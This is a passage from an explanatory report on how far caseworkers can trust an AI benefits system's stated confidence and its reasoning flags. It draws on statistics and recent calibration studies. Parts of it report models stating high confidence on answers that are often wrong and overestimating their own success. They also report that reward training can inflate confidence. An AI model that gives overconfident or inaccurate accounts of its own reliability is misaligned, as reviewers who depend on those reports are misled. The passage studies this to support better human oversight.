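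The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 1,000 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,001 positions in the combined order. The chance that it falls at position 981 or below is therefore 981/1,001, just over 98 percent. The argument assumes nothing about how the model works or how good it is, but it does require exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*). A new treaty on pension reporting would break this condition.

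A valid guarantee may still be useless. If the system stated 95 percent on every claim, the 950 right answers would score 0.05 and the 50 wrong ones 0.95. The 981st score would then be 0.95, and every set would contain both "grant" and "refuse", so the sets would always include the correct outcome but never help a reviewer decide. Angelopoulos and Bates say that the guarantee always holds, but the sets' usefulness depends mainly on the scores.

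The other limitation, which is more serious for a reviewer assessing a single claim, is that the 98 percent is an average over all the claims that might arrive. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which one group makes up 90 percent and another 10 percent. If the sets always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one, coverage is still 90 percent. The benefits office has the same split between routine and overseas claims. At 98 percent coverage, it would expect 20 misses in 1,000 claims. If all 20 were among the 100 overseas claims, coverage for those claims would be only 80 percent. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty, which is the same mistake as reading a 95 percent confidence interval as a statement about one particular interval.

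Better software cannot remove this problem. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Mathematicians had already proved that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 95 percent coverage for every individual patient only if its intervals have infinite expected length. This is because no earlier patient had exactly the same characteristics as the new one, and unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the new patient's response could differ sharply from theirs. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) repeats the impossibility result and notes that newer methods improve coverage for particular inputs in practice but still guarantee only average coverage.

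Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement: 95 percent coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5 percent. Misses then make up at most 0.5 percent of all cases, so even if they all fell in one group that is a tenth of patients, they would affect only 5 percent of that group. The researchers proved that no method can do essentially better than this, so protecting every group requires very wide intervals.

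Protecting a few groups chosen in advance is much easier. If the office had enough overseas claims, it could run the four steps on them separately and get a guarantee for that group. For a target of 90 percent, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that a calibration set of 1,000 cases typically gives a true coverage between 88 and 92 percent. By the same formula, 100 overseas claims would typically give between about 84 and 95 percent.

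A prediction set is also coarse when there are only two possible outcomes. Hullman and colleagues point out that it does not show how credible each item is, whereas someone with a calibrated probability can weigh it directly against the consequences of a mistake. If the office could get a probability calibrated within the slice, it would be more useful than a set for a decision like the caseworker's.

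### An anomaly flag as a diagnostic test

A flag on a reasoning chain can be treated like a positive medical test. It should appear more often when the answer is wrong, but it will sometimes appear when the answer is right. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is, by dividing the probability of the result when the answer is wrong by its probability when the answer is right:

Likelihood ratio of a flag = hit rate / false-alarm rate

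Likelihood ratio of no flag = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the office's anomaly check has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent in both slices. These figures are invented, and a later section covers measured ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a flag and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for no flag.

The odds of an error are the chance of an error divided by the chance of a correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a result are the odds before it multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio. For overseas claims, the odds start at 32/68, or 0.47. A flag triples them to 1.41, which is a probability of 1.41/2.41, or 58.5 percent. The same calculation for both slices gives the following numbers, in which the counts are averages and may not be whole.

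| Claims | Result of check | Number | Wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Flagged | 187.2 | 10.8 | 5.8% |
| Routine | Unflagged | 712.8 | 7.2 | 1.0% |
| Overseas | Flagged | 32.8 | 19.2 | 58.5% |
| Overseas | Unflagged | 67.2 | 12.8 | 19.0% |

The check would flag the woman's overseas claim because it contains two income figures, so the recommendation to refuse it is more likely to be wrong than right. If caseworkers reversed the flagged overseas recommendations and accepted the rest, they would make about 26 errors per 100 overseas claims instead of 32. That would still be a poor way to decide who gets help with the rent.

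A flagged recommendation is much less likely to be wrong on a routine claim, where 94 percent of flagged recommendations are correct. An unflagged recommendation outside the envelope is over three times as likely to be wrong as a flagged one inside it (19.0 against 5.8 percent). A caseworker who sees no anomalies in the reasoning on an overseas claim and some on a routine claim would probably worry about the wrong one. She would also underestimate the risk on the overseas claim if she started from the office's average error rate of 5 percent. The unflagged recommendation would then appear to have only a 2.6 percent chance of error, when the figure for overseas claims is 19 percent.

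The most important of the several assumptions this comparison depends on is that the error rates in the two slices are far apart. The odds of an error start 23 times higher on overseas claims than on routine ones, while the likelihood ratio for a flag is only 6 times the ratio for no flag (3 against 0.5). A flagged routine claim would be more likely to be wrong than an unflagged overseas claim only if that factor of 6 rose above 23. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, this would require a hit rate above 85 percent. Sampling error in the slices doesn't change the result. Even at the least favourable ends of the two intervals from the test record, 3.1 percent for routine claims and 23 percent for overseas ones, the unflagged overseas claim has a 13 percent chance of error and the flagged routine claim less than 9 percent.

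The calculation also assumes that the check works equally well on routine and overseas claims. If it caught 95 percent of errors on overseas claims, with the same false-alarm rate, an unflagged overseas claim would have a 2.9 percent chance of error, lower than that of a flagged routine claim. It is at least as plausible that the check works worse on overseas claims, since an automatic checker may have less information about foreign pensions than about local payslips. Finally, the calculation starts from a measured error rate outside the envelope, so it can't be done if nobody has tested that kind of claim.

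### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

The hit rate alone can't show how good a check is, because flagging every chain would produce a hit rate of 100 percent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the same point about human reviewers and recommends recording false alarms as well as misses. Where natural errors are too rare to measure, it proposes planting known errors in cases that staff have otherwise verified. The benefits office could change the income figure in some correct recommendations and count how many caseworkers catch. The result would apply to errors like the planted ones, but perhaps not to a subtle misreading of residence law.

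Signal detection theory separates how well a check can distinguish wrong answers from how readily it raises an alarm. In the standard model, every chain gives the checker some amount of evidence that the answer is wrong. This amount varies in a bell curve for right answers and in another bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards, for wrong ones. The sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

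d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The decision criterion is the amount of evidence at which the checker raises a flag. For the office's check, d′ = 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1, and the criterion is 0.84 standard deviations above the centre for right answers.

The office can usually change the criterion for flagging without improving the check itself. If a caseworker flags only glaring contradictions, so that the false-alarm rate falls to 5 percent, a check with a d′ of 1.1 has a hit rate of 29 percent. If she flags anything slightly odd and accepts 50 percent false alarms, the hit rate rises to 86 percent. A strict flag is stronger evidence of an error, with a likelihood ratio of 5.8, but its absence provides little reassurance. A lenient flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, but an unflagged overseas claim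 then has an 11 percent chance of error, down from 19.

Raising d′ requires better information, skill or tools. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes a hypothetical organisation that detects 50.0 percent of errors without its automated checker and 91.1 percent with it, both at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. These rates give d′ values of about 1.6 and 3.0, both much higher than the value for the invented check in the benefits office example.

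The formula fails for a perfect score, because z of 100 percent is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. If the check caught all 32 overseas errors, the corrected hit rate would be 32.5/33, or 98.5 percent. The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate.

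### When a claim is worth checking

Suppose a wrong decision costs L and a check costs K, in staff time or any other common unit. If p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, accepting it without a check has an expected cost of p × L. Checking costs K, and for the moment assume that a check always finds the error. A check is then worthwhile when

p × L > K, or equivalently p > K/L

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses a more general threshold for decisions with two options and two outcomes. The threshold depends on the value of each of the four combinations of option and outcome, and it reduces to K/L when a check costs the same whether or not it finds anything.

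If an error costs ten times as much as a check, a claim is worth checking when its chance of error is above 10 percent. Overseas claims are above that threshold whether flagged (58.5 percent) or not (19.0 percent), and routine claims are below it whether flagged (5.8 percent) or not (1.0 percent). So the caseworker should check every overseas claim and no routine ones. The flag doesn't change any of these decisions, even though it triples the odds of an error.

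| Policy for 1,000 claims | Checks | Errors left | Total cost, in checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Check every flagged claim | 220 | 20 | 420 |
| Check every overseas claim | 100 | 18 | 280 |
| Check overseas and flagged routine claims | 287 | 7 | 359 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Checking every flagged claim takes 50 percent more effort than checking the overseas claims, and it leaves slightly more errors. If an office told its caseworkers only to look for faults in the reasoning, they would spend most of their effort on routine claims where the recommendation was right.

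Flags matter more at other cost ratios. On routine claims, the flag determines whether a check is worthwhile when an error costs between about 17 and 99 times as much as a check. A wrong refusal that leads to an eviction could easily be in that range. Under the strict criterion, a flagged routine claim has a 10.6 percent chance of error, which is just enough to justify a check even at 10 to 1.

The threshold K/L assumes that a check always finds the error, which is generous. If caseworkers find only a fraction s of the errors, the benefit of checking shrinks to p × s × L, and the threshold rises to K/(s × L). With s at one half, the threshold becomes 20 percent, and the unflagged overseas claims, at 19.0 percent, fall just below it. The office's way of checking is then too weak to be worth its cost for these claims, but that doesn't make them safe to accept. A better check, such as writing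 to the foreign authority, may be worth paying for. Checks can also do harm if caseworkers overturn correct recommendations, and the office would have to subtract that harm from the benefit.

### Why confidence and flags cannot simply be combined

The test record gives a 58.5 percent chance that the system is wrong about the woman's refusal. Starting from the stated confidence and updating it with the flag gives a much lower figure. The system is 90 percent confident in the refusal, which means odds of 1 to 9 that it is wrong. The flag triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance of error. This calculation has two mistakes.

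A confidence figure may be badly calibrated within the slice. If the system had stated 95 percent confidence on every claim, the same calculation would give 13.6 percent for a flagged overseas claim, again compared with 58.5 percent.

The other problem would remain even if the confidence were calibrated in every slice. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio is correct only if flags are equally common at every level of confidence among wrong answers, and likewise among right answers. This condition, called conditional independence, is unlikely to hold because the confidence and the flag often draw on the same evidence. Finlay and colleagues distinguish confidence stated before reasoning, which can depend only on the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which can also depend on the reasoning chain and the answer. In the second case, the model may already have lowered its confidence because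 of the contradiction that the caseworker notices. Suppose its stated confidence is 70 percent whenever its chain contains a contradiction, and 30 percent of those answers are wrong. A caseworker who then tripled the odds of error would count the contradiction twice and put the chance of error at 56 percent instead of 30 percent.

Confidence stated before the reasoning avoids part of this overlap but still isn't independent of the anomaly flag. For example, a claim with five foreign documents may lower the model's initial confidence and also make its reasoning more likely to be muddled.

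The safest approach is for the office to take tested claims from the same slice with similar confidence and the same flag result, and count how many were wrong. But the groups quickly become small. Five bands of confidence, each with and without a flag, would leave an average of ten overseas claims per group, and ten claims without an error still allow an error rate of up to 26 percent. A statistical model that estimates the weights of confidence and flags together would use the data more efficiently, but the office would have to test it on fresh claims. With as few as 100 overseas claims, it may be better to use only confidence or only flags, whichever more clearly separates right answers from wrong ones.

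### When calibrated confidence still misleads

Even a well calibrated confidence score can be hard for a person to use. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which showing people a model's confidence helped them adjust their trust in the model but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offer a mathematical explanation that starts from the reviewer having her own opinion.

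In their model, a person forms her own confidence that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, then sees the AI's confidence and decides. They assume that if a rational person would say yes at certain levels of her own and the AI's confidence, she would also say yes if either were higher. They call this way of deciding monotone. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated, the person's own confidence rises with the true probability, and every monotone way of deciding is worse than the best possible one.

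Their proof uses a three-by-three grid of confidence levels. Suppose the benefits office has 600 claims, 100 in each filled cell of the table, and each percentage is the share of claimants who are really eligible.

| Caseworker's confidence that the claimant is eligible | AI states 40% | AI states 50% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no claims | no claims |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no claims |
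| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated because the average in each column equals the confidence it states. The caseworker's judgement is also informative, since 20 percent of claimants are eligible when her confidence is low, 50 percent when it is medium and 60 percent when it is high. But when the AI states 50 percent, she should grant claims if her confidence is medium and refuse them if it is high. She would be unlikely to guess this, but if she did, she would decide 80 percent of the 600 claims correctly, compared with 70 percent under the best monotone rule.

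The problem arises because the AI's confidence is calibrated on average over all caseworkers' opinions but not within each level of opinion. This can happen when the caseworker knows something the AI does not, perhaps from an interview. The grid is artificial, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that one such reversal is enough to cause the problem if the two cells lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold. The problem can arise even if the AI states the exact probability given everything in the file.

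The remedy they propose is a condition called human alignment. Let h be the person's confidence and b the AI's. For any two pairs of values with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, perfect alignment requires

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′)

Alignment requires that if both the caseworker and the AI are at least as confident about one group of claims as about another, the first group contains at least as large a share of eligible claimants. Under this condition, some monotone decision rule is optimal. If alignment fails by a small amount α, the loss is at most a multiple of α. When a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, that bound is 2.5α, so a violation of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

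One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which calibrates the AI's confidence separately within each level of the person's confidence. Most systems instead show the same confidence to everyone. In the grid, a multicalibrated AI would have to state 20 percent instead of 50 for the claims in the bottom middle cell. It could do so only if the caseworker recorded her opinion before seeing the recommendation and the office had enough past claims at each level.

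The evidence that alignment improves real decisions is modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI advice separated the two possible answers better than the AI alone only on the task with the best alignment, recognising American cities from photographs. On the other three, the AI alone did better. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers advise caution.

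*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment on 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

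That gap came from changing what the people knew, which a benefits office can't do. The more relevant comparison kept the cards the same and adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration. The adjustment reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the rate of best guesses by only about 2 points. The researchers expect a larger effect with finer adjustment and more data, but this hasn't been shown yet.

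Alignment should also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz and colleagues study the losses a decision-maker accumulates while learning when to follow the AI. If a caseworker has 4 levels of confidence and the AI has 100, she may have to learn the right decision for each of 400 combinations. Under perfect alignment she needs only 4 cut-offs, one for each level of her confidence, and the bound on her losses no longer depends on how many values the AI can state. Their result assumes that she finds out the correct answer after every decision, whichever way she decided. In the benefits office, where wrong grants seldom come to light, a caseworker could keep using a bad cut-off for years.

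## How well current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

The 90 percent on the caseworker's screen could have come from any of three procedures. The simplest is to instruct the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 with its answer. This adds only a few words of output and works with any model, so reviewers are most likely to see this kind of figure. It is also easy to distort. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the number may partly reflect the wording of the request and the model's habits in following instructions, as well as its uncertainty.

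The office could also measure confidence using the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The office could record the probability of "refuse" at the point where the recommendation appears. This needs almost no extra computing, but many companies do not release the probabilities for their commercial models. The method also works badly once a model has written out its reasoning. If the text already ends with "so the claimant is over the limit", the word "refuse" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the income calculation was right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when comparing the two methods in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. For the three models with both measures, the calibration errors were similar, and stated confidence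 was often slightly better.

The office could also run the same claim 20 times and count how often each recommendation appears. If 17 runs recommend refusal, the agreement is 85 percent. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it costs 20 times as much as a single run. Agreement measures how stable the answer is, so if the model misreads the foreign pension the same way in every run, agreement will be 100 percent even though the answer is wrong.

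### How confidence varies with the model and the difficulty

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private four-option questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, multi-step arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

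Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103, although Gemini was right 83 percent of the time and Claude 76 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, even though it is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.227. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent. This comparison is harsher than it looks, because a model that is right 67 percent of the time and always states 67 percent would also score worse than the guesser, at 0.22 (0.67 × 0.33), despite being equally well calibrated and far more accurate. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get by always stating its own overall accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 does much better than this baseline (0.103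 against 0.182), and Gemini 2.5 Pro does no better. Flash-Lite does much worse (0.367 against 0.247), so users would have been better off ignoring its stated confidence and assuming 55 percent every time.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 59 percent, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people, which they call the hard-easy effect. Part of the explanation is statistical. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

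To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year range, models stated 34.2 percent on average, when the true figure was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5 percent, and the true figure was 92.0 percent.

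The study also measured how many points of overconfidence each model gained for each point of added difficulty. A model whose confidence never changed would gain exactly one. Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 3 gained 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.053. In the benefits office, a system like Haiku 3 would be slightly underconfident on routine claims and far too confident on overseas ones, where the caseworker most needs a warning.

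### How often answers stated above 90 percent are wrong

A reviewer is most tempted to skip a check when a model states very high confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models in this range on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events. All the questions were settled after October 1, 2025, the latest date in any of the models' training data, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Nel instructed the models to be calibrated.

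When models stated more than 90 percent confidence, between 14.7 and 32.4 percent of their answers were wrong. A calibrated model would have been wrong on fewer than 10 percent. The gap in the table is mean confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Wrong when above 90% | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 20.8% | 12.0 points |
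| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 14.7% | 28.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 31.1% | 29.8 points |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 27.7% | 39.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 32.4% | 29.7 points |

The error rates at stated confidence above 90 percent are based on few answers. DeepSeek's 14.7 percent is consistent with 5 errors in 34 answers, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 31 percent. The order of the models in that column is therefore weak evidence of how their true error rates compare.

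A more serious problem with the published calibration errors in the last column is that some models seem to have misinterpreted the confidence question. Nel asked each model to answer yes or no and then to give its confidence that the outcome would be "yes", so a confident "no" should have come with a low number. GPT-5.2-XHigh answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, so it was almost certainly giving its confidence in its own answer. Nel's calculation nevertheless compares its numbers with how often the outcome was "yes". The "accuracy" figures in his calibration table add up to 121 questions for this model, which is the number that ended in "yes", whereas the model got 196 right. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 numbers below 50, so it mostly followed the instruction. A good part of the published difference between the two models therefore seems to come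 from how they interpreted the instruction. The mix-up has little effect on the columns for mean confidence and for errors above 90 percent, because they count a low number as confidence in "no". Those columns still show that every model was overconfident.

### Why the same figure can mean different things

The most recent of these tests is closer to office work. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote a set of fictional finance and insurance documents and 41 questions that each require linking facts from several of them. Models from six companies used software tools to search a folder of these documents and answered each question three times, rating their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other these were buried among irrelevant ones.

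With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, with a mean of 98.5, and 82.9 percent were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with a mean of 94.5, and 94.8 percent of those were right. Of its 20 answers between 80 and 89, 65 percent were right. A reviewer could treat a confidence below 90 from Fable 5 as a reason to check the answer, but could not do the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose confidence never fell below 90 in this condition.

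With the full folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or above for 118 of 123 answers and got 81.4 percent of those right. Fable 5 became mildly overconfident, with 88.9 percent right against a mean stated confidence of 93.5. Its answers with a stated confidence between 80 and 89 were again right about 65 percent of the time.

The exact size of the gaps is uncertain because the automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong when their wording was unexpected. Sánchez found that a more flexible rule would change 46 of the roughly 1,470 answers from wrong to right. Across all six models, 72 percent of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more under the original grading, compared with about half under a provisional regrading. He found many confident errors under every scoring method he tried.

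Sánchez also gave most of the models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on it, with a mean confidence of 97.9 and an accuracy of 97.1 percent. When the folder held only the relevant documents, its mean confidence was practically the same, but its accuracy was 14 points lower. Fable 5 also answered 97.1 percent of the chart questions correctly, but its mean confidence was 89.3, slightly lower than on the documents, where it was less accurate. An office that had used the chart results to calibrate either model would have misread its confidence on documents.

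### Predicting success before starting

An office might want to ask the system in advance which claims it can handle and send the rest to staff. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could predict their own success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most were better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one to the next.

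The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in turn, which it could accept or decline, gaining a dollar for a success and losing one for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half, which means that accepting everything would earn nothing on average. All the models kept predicting a success rate above 50 percent, even though they could see their earlier results. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth task, mainly because they accepted fewer tasks. They hardly improved at picking tasks they could solve. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

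Working through a long task also did little to improve models' confidence estimates. Ten models worked on 500 multi-step software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

### Whether more reasoning improves calibration

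Nel concludes from GPT-5.2-XHigh's results that extended reasoning harms calibration. Michael and colleagues found the opposite on LifeEval, where five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for six ordinary chat models, although the two groups scored nearly equally on the task. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models did no better than others on the software repairs, and sometimes did worse.

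The scoring explains much of Nel's result. Without the mix-up over "yes", GPT-5.2-XHigh is overconfident by about 15 points on average, similar to Qwen3-235B. The three models he describes as using extended reasoning still have larger gaps than the other two. But the five models come from five different companies, and he told all of them to reason before answering, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of extended reasoning.

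Model generation could explain part of the opposite result, because the chat models on LifeEval included old ones such as Claude Haiku 3. It can't explain all of it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of 2.5 points while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller chat model from the same generation, had 9.8. The chat models were also told to reason step by step, so the difference between the groups probably came from their training or size rather than from whether they wrote out their reasoning.

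The type of task probably matters too. In LifeEval, everything that makes a question hard is stated in the question, and a model that thinks longer can work out a rough probability. In software repair, the model can't see the tests that will determine whether it succeeded, and more thinking may only produce more arguments for the solution it has already chosen. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

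In the cleanest comparison, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The calibration errors were 7.8, 6.7 and 7.6 points, differences no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Some extra reasoning may help a little, but high effort did no better than standard. A reviewer has no good reason to trust a confidence figure more because it follows a long chain of reasoning.

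### How training changes stated confidence

Companies train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a wrong answer stated with 99 percent confidence gets the same reward as one stated with low confidence. Michael and colleagues suspect, as does Nel, that training on human ratings adds to the problem, because people may prefer answers that sound sure.

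The usual remedy is to score the confidence as well. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, give a right answer stated with confidence p a reward of 2p − p², and a wrong one −p². If the model's true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest when p = q. A model that is right 70 percent of the time would earn 0.49 on average by stating 70 percent, but only 0.40 by stating 100. At the honest figure the reward is q², so the model also gains by being right more often.

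In the main experiment, on factual questions, this training reduced the calibration error from 38.3 to 4.9 points, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. The share of the model's errors with a stated confidence above 70 percent fell from 88.6 to 3.9 percent.

Finlay and colleagues compared several rewards by training the same models on mathematics problems with each one. The table gives the larger model's results on new mathematics problems. The last column gives its results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, where it answered only about 5 percent correctly.

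| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.1% | 13.7 points | 0.609 | 88.7 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 83.3% | 16.2 points | 0.528 | 94.2 points |
| Confidence also scored, stated after the answer (RLCR) | 82.6% | 2.9 points | 0.807 | 43.7 points |
| Confidence also scored, stated before reasoning (CoCA-lite) | 82.8% | 2.3 points | 0.508 | 75.6 points |
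| Confidence scored both before and after (CALIBER) | 81.7% | 2.2 points | 0.797 | 39.9 points |

Rewarding only right answers made the model more accurate but made its stated confidence nearly useless. On both tests, accuracy and calibration error add up to more than 99 percent, as one would expect if the model states almost 100 percent confidence every time.

CALIBER, the researchers' own method, trains the model to match its first confidence estimate, made before reasoning, to the share of its attempts at that problem that succeed. The model learns to match its second estimate to whether the particular answer was right. When the researchers swapped these targets, the larger model's calibration error on mathematics rose from 2.2 to 8.7 points.

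### A good calibration score from constant confidence

CoCA-lite's confidence on mathematics hardly differs between right and wrong answers (its AUROC is 0.508), even though its calibration error there is the second lowest of the seven versions that Finlay and colleagues compared. An office that chose by calibration error alone might well pick it. The researchers suspect that the model's confidence is nearly constant, and their other results support this. On three further tests its accuracy was 61, 62 and 5 percent, and adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives about 80 percent each time. The model seems to have learned to state roughly 80 percent on mathematics, where it is right 83 percent of the time, and to have kept doing so even on the test where it was right only 5 percent of the time.

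A model that states the same confidence for every answer, like the benefits system that stated 95 percent on every claim, scores well on calibration if that number matches its overall accuracy. That score is fragile because the model's accuracy shifts with the mix of questions while its stated confidence stays the same.

### Pitfalls of rewarding confidence

Training that scores a model's stated confidence can leave the model repeating a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 5 percent of answers sampled from three small reasoning models had a stated confidence below 50 percent, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states during training. The paper also proves that the push towards or away from a given value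 is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model states 95 percent in 99 of 100 attempts, training will almost never reward it for stating 40 percent, even when 40 percent would score higher.

Training one of these models with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The model's stated confidence had mainly moved between a few high values until the average was about right. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, its success rate fell by 39.1 percent, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 percent. Finlay and colleagues got a large rise in AUROC with a version of the same method, so the problem is not inevitable. The two teams used different models, and the difference in results may be due to how widely each model's confidence varied before training.

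Wang and colleagues propose first widening that spread by training the model to imitate examples with a full range of confidence values. They set each example's confidence to the average of two numbers. One is the share of 50 attempts at the problem that succeeded, and the other is 1 if the example's own answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, a right answer gets 80 percent confidence and a wrong one gets 30 percent. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones. Wang and colleagues report better calibration and discrimination with all five training methods they tried.

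A model rewarded only for matching its stated confidence to its accuracy could earn a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Finlay and colleagues therefore keep a separate reward for correct answers.

Neither precaution makes the training carry over to every kind of question. CALIBER reduced the larger model's calibration error to 2.2 points on mathematics but left it at 39.9 points on SimpleQA. A supplier's statement that it has trained a model to be calibrated is therefore useful only as far as the training questions resemble the office's claims.

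### Recalibrating on local cases

An office can correct a confidence scale without changing the model. It groups tested cases of the kind the system will handle by stated confidence, then replaces each stated figure with the share of answers in that group that were right. Suppose the benefits system stated 90 percent or more on 60 of the 100 overseas claims in the test, and 45 of those 60 recommendations were right. The screen should display 75 percent for such a claim. With only 60 claims, the true figure could be anywhere from about 62 to 85 percent, and the office should display that range too.

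When the groups are small, a formula can use the data more efficiently. Nel recommends temperature scaling or Platt scaling before anyone bases a decision on a model's confidence. Platt scaling converts the stated confidence p into a corrected figure r by

log(r / (1 − r)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

where the office chooses a and b to fit its tested cases. Temperature scaling is the simpler version with b = 0. The office should check the fit on claims that it did not use to choose a and b.

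Recalibration cannot add information, because as long as a is positive, the formula keeps the claims in the same order and the AUROC stays the same. For a system like GPT-5.6 Sol on the document questions, the correction would turn nearly every 98 into about 83. That would stop a reviewer from trusting the system too much, but it would not show which 17 of every 100 answers were wrong.

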